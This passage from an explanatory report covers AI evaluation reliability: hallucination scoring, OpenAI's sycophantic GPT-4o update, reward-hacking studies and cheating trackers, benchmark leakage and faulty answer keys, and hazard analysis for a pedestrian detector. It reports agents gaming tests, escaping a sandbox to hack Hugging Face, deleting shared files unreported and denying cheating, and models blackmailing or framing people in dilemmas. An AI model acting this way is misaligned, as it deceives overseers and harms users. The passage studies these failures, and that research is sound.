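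Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. Let *c* be the model's confidence, meaning its chance of being right, and *k* the penalty for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × k

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only when c > k/(1 + k). If the examiner wants answers only above a confidence of *t*, setting k/(1 + k) = t and solving for *k* gives

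k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should not answer. With this penalty, the guesser's score in the earlier example falls from 680 to −280, while the honest model's score stays at 600.

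Separate tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more won't help much while the best-known tests still reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmark tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still rank below an answer with errors.

This argument is mostly theoretical. It shows how a model should behave to maximise its score, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from the way developers grade them. The proposed penalty also works only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning.

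Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring treats a trivial mistake and a dangerous one alike, and that it suits a question about one date better than a long biography with a few errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined hallucination so broadly that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from errors directly.

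Fixing the benchmarks may not be enough, because users may prefer a chatbot that always has an answer. If they do, a company that trains on its users' approval could bring the guessing back.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o partly on its users' approval, and the model became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

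OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

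Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours honesty. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest reply scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. Training then favours flattery, even though the main signal has more than twice the weight of the ratings.

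OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results, and those users seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model just trained to earn good ratings was likely to do well whether or not its advice was good.

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave its numbers more weight than its testers' impressions and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed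 too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The testers' hunches came from a different source than the training reward, so they could reveal a fault that user ratings could not, though one episode doesn't show that hunches are usually better than metrics.

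### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A measure often becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed a version of it for monetary policy in 1975.

Part of the gap between scores and real quality is purely statistical. Suppose answers vary in real quality and, independently, in how much the grader overrates them, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. If a developer keeps only the answers with very high scores, then on average half of their score advantage over a typical answer comes from real quality and half from grading error. The chosen answers are better than average, but their scores overstate how much better, and the overstatement grows as the developer selects for higher scores.

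An AI agent can make a flawed measure of success worse by finding ways to increase its error. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might rewrite the test file so that the broken program passes. In reward hacking, the unintended behaviour itself earns the reward, unlike in the CoinRun game, where the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

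Cheating can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident appears in the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

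### From cheating to wider misalignment

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may start to misbehave elsewhere, much as models did after fine-tuning on insecure code. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks of the kind the company uses for its products. The models that discovered how to cheat then showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests.

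Outsiders couldn't check the result directly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with four open models and programming tasks that had three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts. Only two of the four then learned to cheat.

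The wider misalignment was much less consistent. Among the models that learned to cheat after reading the invented documents, overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. One version did so 65% of the time. In a third setup, which combined the prompts and the documents, one model became less misaligned.

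The documents may also have contributed. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after they were given the documents about the loopholes but before any reinforcement learning. No such rise occurred in Anthropic's study. Golechha and colleagues conclude that learning to cheat can lead to wider misalignment, but does not do so reliably in open models. According to InternetUA, Anthropic has since found the effect again in a study published in August 2026, where models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

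### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

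The tracker gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results for 20 models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
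| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large differences in how often models cheat, even between models from one developer, suggest that making agents more capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. AISI similarly attributes cheating largely to developers' training techniques, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

But a low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. On its cybersecurity tasks, the five models' cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems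 outside the task and probed the testing software for answers. These were older models on different tasks, so the rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's.

Such cheating also distorts the tests that developers use to judge a model. AISI points out that a model can appear to have an ability it lacks if it exploits a flaw in a task, so human reviewers at AISI checked the runs behind its published scores. Asking the models wasn't enough, since some denied cheating, and reading their written reasoning didn't expose every case. Efroni tries to avoid this problem by planting known loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes counts of cheating more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

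The rate of cheating also depends on what agents are told and what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The cheating also carried over to new problems. An auditor who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat.

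Little is known about how common cheating is in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, and a language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many successful tasks went unreported, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how often cheating happens.

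### Training on cases like the test

The obvious remedy for a model that does badly on a safety test is to train it on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

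The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 replies that resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Training on replies that also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these replies, containing about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), reduced it to about 1%.

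Another training dataset looked quite different from the test. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself never had a chance to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to those in the test.

The two approaches had different results on a separate automated audit, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in that audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Someone who looked only at the original test would have thought the two models equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

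The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, so unfamiliar-looking data isn't enough on its own.

Anthropic had already used test-like dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training dilemmas. Separate audits can also miss serious problems. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the rules.

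## When are the tests themselves faulty?

Even a well-chosen metric is misleading when the test is faulty. The model may have had access to the answers, the answer key may be wrong, or the questions may measure a different ability from the one the test is named after. Leaked answers inflate the model's score, while errors in the key usually lower it.

A faulty test can make a model's score too high or too low, and both errors matter for safety. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, test results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. An inflated score can lead a hospital to rely on a model that isn't good enough. A score that is too low can hide a dangerous ability, and the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs.

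### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the training data or a model's inputs contain information that would be unavailable in real use, which inflates test scores. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers in which researchers had reported leakage in their own fields, affecting 294 studies across 17 fields. A later list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. One review of legal research found faults in 156 of 171 papers, and one of software engineering research found them in 11 of 58.

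These counts don't give an overall rate, because nobody drew a representative sample of papers. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the text of a paper and never checked its code. They sort the errors into eight types:

| Type | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| No test set | Tested the model on the records it had trained on |
| Joint preprocessing | Filled in missing values, or multiplied rare cases, before splitting the data |
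| Joint feature selection | Chose features by how well they worked on all the records, including the test records |
| Duplicates | Left copies of the same record in both the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate features | Gave the model an input that reveals the answer |
| Temporal leakage | Trained on later records and tested on earlier ones |
| Related records | Put data from the same patient in both sets |
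| Sampling bias | Tested on an unrepresentative selection of cases |

Joint feature selection, which means choosing features using the training and test records together, can make worthless inputs look useful. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 features that are all coin flips and picks the one that best matches the diagnoses of 20 test patients. At least one feature will almost certainly match 16 or more of them, so a model that uses the best match will score at least 80% on the test but be right only half the time on new patients. Researchers who make this mistake usually use the training records as well when selecting features, which weakens the effect without removing it.

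Test records that duplicate training records can inflate a model's score. If a model is right on 70% of new cases and on every case it has memorised, and 30% of the test records are such copies, it will score 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%.

Some leaks are visible only to someone who knows the subject. One study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. Another, on diagnosing autism, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest. This is leakage only in a loose sense, because the omission gave the model no information about the answers, but it still inflated the score.

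Kapoor and Narayanan then reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political-science journals had reported that complex models, such as random forests, far outperformed logistic regression. Of the 124 papers their search found, 12 predicted civil war, tested on held-out data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and these were the only ones that had claimed complex models performed better.

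In one of these papers, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test records together. Two others misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and the fourth included proxies for the outcome among its features. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage also affected logistic regression, but the complex models gained more from it because they could fit spurious patterns more easily.

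Small test sets were another problem. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any measure of uncertainty. One reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

To catch leakage earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a form with 21 questions. Researchers have to argue that they kept the training and test data apart, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the cases their claim is about. The form would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, but Kapoor and Narayanan already knew what was wrong with those papers. According to Princeton University, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. A reviewer without the code and data therefore can't tell whether researchers have filled in the form correctly.

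### Coding tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task is based on a problem already reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own repair. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Many of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it named SWE-bench Verified.

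Even this filtered set had many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were so strict that they rejected many correct repairs, and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned.

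In one task, users of a tool called pylint wanted its diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function accepts. The original fix added a function named "get_annotation". The hidden tests load that function by name, but the description doesn't mention it, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. Another task came from a fix for three separate bugs, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

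The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tasks are more common among those than in the whole benchmark. The figure amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit skipped the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept incomplete repairs.

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, made by the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also adopted it for a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models' score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

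OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter checked each task, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports.

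This audit found that some tests were too strict, some descriptions left out requirements or misled the model, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%. Agents may therefore be worse at noticing the faults that inflate scores.

The high scores were a sign of trouble. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so the model also passed at least 36 with a different main fault. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or known the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks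 models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

### Wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice tests are simpler to grade, but their answer keys contain errors too. One of the best-known, MMLU, dates from 2020 and has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found faults ranging from questions with no clear answer to copying mistakes, such as a key that lists C where the original source gave B. The paper also introduced MMLU-Redux, a sample of the questions corrected by experts.

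In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between models to look for more errors. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong on all 63 of these that the researchers could settle, and the models were right on 61 of them. One disputed question asked what happens when a country imports an entertainment system. According to the key, its net exports and GDP would both fall, while the models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same.

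Unanimous disagreement is therefore strong evidence that a key is wrong, but it misses most errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those, or 40%. Outside MMLU-Redux, Yue and Vance found 29 wrong keys. If the method catches 40% of errors there as well, there are about 73 wrong keys (29/0.4), and about 44 of them are still undiscovered.

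Such errors can change how models compare if they affect some models more than others. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a medical test in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing other models' answers. It flagged 136 keys, and 125 of those flags stood after a second reviewer tried to defend each key. Removing those 125 questions raised the accuracy of all 12 models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. But *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second after a revision. When most models score close to the maximum on a test, a few faulty questions can decide the ranking.

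The grading software can be at fault even when the answer key is right. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) scored identical answers to questions about images under different rules. The choice of rule made no difference when every reply was a clear letter, but with rambling replies it moved scores by as much as 22 points on one benchmark.

### Tests that understate ability

Faulty questions and grading can make models look much less capable than they are. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks on which leading models appeared weak. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the question or the grader in 148 of the 152 cases they reviewed, and the model in four. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the grading software gave it no credit because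 the answer key had the equal expression (√6/18)P.

The corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. A regulator relying on the original CritPt score would have thought that the model failed two-thirds of these problems, when it could solve most of them.

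The "before" and "after" scores don't cover the same questions, though. Only 116 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam remained in the corrected set. A model that scored 47% on the full set and failed all 86 excluded questions would rise to about 82% without improving any answer, so the new score depends heavily on whether the experts were right to exclude those questions. On four of the benchmarks, the experts also reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Reviewing only failures can't reveal wrong answers that the grader accepted, so it will tend to raise the score. This objection applies less to the CritPt result, because the model scored 82.6% on the 56 audited problems when graded against solutions the experts had derived themselves, even before they repaired any question.

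### Contamination

Contamination is a form of leakage in which a language model's training data included test questions or answers. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the tasks and their solutions come from public code that developers commonly use for training.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had a parameter with that name.

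The company then automated the search. For every task, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It had the task's description, solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't given away the answer.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description word for word and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original file. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix after receiving part of a description, which said that the software shouldn't query its database when a username is missing. A good programmer could have worked out most of that fix from the hint, but the original also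 covered a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. The Gemini result is stronger evidence of memorization because an identification number contains no clue to the solution.

This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much their scores had benefited. OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks affected. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tried to measure the effect by pairing each SWE-bench Verified task with a similar repair from the same project that was not in the benchmark. They discarded pairs in which either description gave away the answer. Then they asked each model to name up to three files that needed changing, and calculated

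gap = average of (result on benchmark task − result on matched task)

GPT-4.1 named a correct file in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones, a gap of 10 points. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval ran from −3 to +23 points, so chance could explain the gap. If the gap stayed at 10 points, about 170 pairs would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. The repairs for the matched tasks were also public, and the model may have seen those too. If it had, the gap would understate the benefit of having seen a task.

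Yang and colleagues had also planned to compare how often each model reproduced lines from the original repair. Before relying on the scoring program, they checked its results against their own reading of the answers. The program had reported two reproductions for one of the two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both were false alarms. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from that comparison. An auditor who skipped this check might have reported contamination based on a faulty detector.

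Answers can also reach a model during the test, through a web search or because the testing software includes them by mistake. Yang and colleagues couldn't fully rule out any of these routes in nine setups on a public leaderboard for AI agents, and they confirmed that the software had leaked information in four. Keeping a benchmark out of training data is not enough if the agent can get the answers during the test.

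### Construct validity

A test can have correct answer keys and no leaks and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or property it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to infer them from answers to questions.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The papers date from 2018 to 2024 and come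 from academic conferences, so the review leaves out many of the tests that AI companies write for themselves.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example. It is a set of school mathematics problems that its creators also recommended for studying informal reasoning. Solving one takes reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of these the model lacks. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they have seen the originals. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity about what its scores imply for reasoning in general.

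Researchers can also check validity by comparing tests with one another. Tests of the same property should rank models similarly, and tests of different properties should agree less. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings, after setting aside eight that didn't separate the models well or had formatting problems.

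The safety benchmarks often failed the first check. For example, tests of bias frequently ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders, and so did tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The capability benchmarks failed the second check, because tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as well as with other tests of knowledge. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to produce similar rankings, and sharing this grading method predicted agreement better than sharing a subject did.

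A popular test called BBQ asks questions about social stereotypes. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct choice is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues compared BBQ's accuracy score with other benchmarks by calculating

average correlation with reasoning tests − average correlation with other bias tests

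ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative. The result was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy resembles a test of reasoning more than it resembles other tests of bias.

Two tests of bias can agree only weakly without either being faulty, because bias may consist of several separate tendencies, and a model could have one without the others. Strong agreement can also mislead, because some models are better at nearly everything and so score well even on unrelated tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from test scores often recover little more than the size of the model. Kearns's own method accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that ignores measurement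 error.

Accuracy on BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. A company that improves its model's reasoning could therefore report progress on bias without having reduced it.

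## How is a hazard traced back to data, model and metric?

Developers and researchers often find faults in data or metrics only after a model has performed badly. Hazard analysis is meant to find them earlier. Safety engineers start with a harm, work out which system behaviour could lead to it, and look for weaknesses in the data, model or metric that could cause that behaviour.

A good example is SMIRK, a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a simulated car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the detector's complete safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

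### From hazard to requirements

SMIRK's radar scans for objects ahead. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and the detection passes some further checks, the car brakes at full power.

SMIRK's developers identified two hazards in a workshop. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something else, such as a traffic cone. This "ghost braking" can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

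The safety requirement derived from these hazards is that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Performance requirements make this testable. The network must correctly detect pedestrians within 80 metres in 93% of images, and miss pedestrians within 50 metres in no more than 7%. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range.

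A person looks much the same from one image to the next, so a network's misses tend to come in runs. If misses were independent, a network that misses 7% of pedestrians would miss the same person in five consecutive images only about twice in a million times (0.07⁵). Because misses are not independent, the developers added a limit on repeated misses within five consecutive images.

The robustness requirements define when the performance must hold. SMIRK must detect people of any size and appearance, in any upright pose, under all the conditions it is designed for. It is designed only for rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

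### Four ways to look for causes

Suppose a carmaker wants a similar detector that also works at night. Its engineers could use any of four methods to find out what might make the detector fail.

The first is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted it to machine learning. A team of experts divides the system into parts, including steps such as data collection and labelling. They combine each part's attributes with guide words to suggest ways it could depart from the plan, and then record the consequences, causes and remedies. For the detector's dataset, some entries might be:

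| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No pedestrians in night scenes | The car fails to brake for people after dark |
| Less | Too few partly hidden pedestrians | The car brakes late for someone stepping out from behind a van |
| Wrong | Labels that place people too far from the road | The car treats someone in its path as safely to one side |

A fault tree starts from one harmful event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian at night, and works down through its possible causes. The analyst marks whether each event needs all of the causes below it or just one. Here the detector must miss the pedestrian and the driver must fail to brake. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians and the driver fails to brake for 5% of those, the car hits 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of pedestrians. The 5% must be measured on the pedestrians the detector misses. If these are mostly people in dark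 clothes, whom drivers also struggle to see, the driver might fail to brake for 40% of them, and the car would then hit 0.8% of all pedestrians. Below the missed detection, the analyst would add causes such as a lack of night training images.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst takes each component or step, asks how it could fail, and follows the effects through to the whole system. For example, an annotator labelling images for a self-driving car might skip people who are half hidden by parked vehicles. The network would then learn to treat such people as background, and the car might not brake for them.

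System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, examines who or what controls each part of a system. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of the commands and feedback between people and machines. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst asks why this might happen. For example, the detector might not trigger braking at night because it was not trained on night images, and the driver might not step in because they assume it works in the dark. STPA can find hazards that arise from the way people and components interact, even if each component passes its own tests.

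Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) compare all four methods in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* but do not report how many hazards each one finds. They consider HAZOP and STPA good for finding a broad range of hazards early, and fault trees and FMEA better for detailed checks. HAZOP takes a lot of work and depends on expert judgement, a fault tree needs a hazard to start from, FMEA can miss interactions between failures, and STPA produces so many scenarios that it is hard to know which to address first. They recommend using all four, based on a qualitative comparison rather than a trial in which different teams analysed the same dataset.

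### From requirements to data

Once engineers know the hazards, they have to show that the data and the model keep those hazards under control. SMIRK's developers followed a six-stage method from the University of York, described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Each stage produces part of the safety case, and if the team finds a problem in one stage, it may have to return to another.

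The first stage, scoping, determines which of the system's safety requirements the machine-learning component must meet. The component may be responsible for less if a radar or a human driver provides a backup. The second stage translates the component's safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements like SMIRK's.

In the third stage, data management, the team writes requirements for the data under four headings:

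- **Relevance:** the data must match the intended use. For a pedestrian detector, the camera must sit where it will sit on the car, so aerial pictures of the road won't do.
- **Completeness:** the data must cover the range of conditions the system will meet. A car that drives at all hours needs images taken in sunshine, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and under street lamps.
- **Accuracy:** the labels must be right, which requires a rule for difficult cases. For partly hidden pedestrians, AMLAS suggests recording the position of the edge closest to the roadway.
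- **Balance:** the examples must be suitably distributed across groups and conditions. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's mostly male kidney data as a case where the developers should have set such a requirement.

Complete data coverage is rarely possible. In one of AMLAS's examples, a detector has to recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That is 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, before allowing for differences in distance or speed. The team therefore has to identify the gaps in the data and explain why they are acceptable.

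The team also divides the data into three sets. Developers build the model with the development data, which includes the usual training and validation sets, and check it themselves on the internal test data. A separate team collects the verification data, which the developers never see. Its purpose is to find realistic ways to make the model fail, so it should include many difficult cases.

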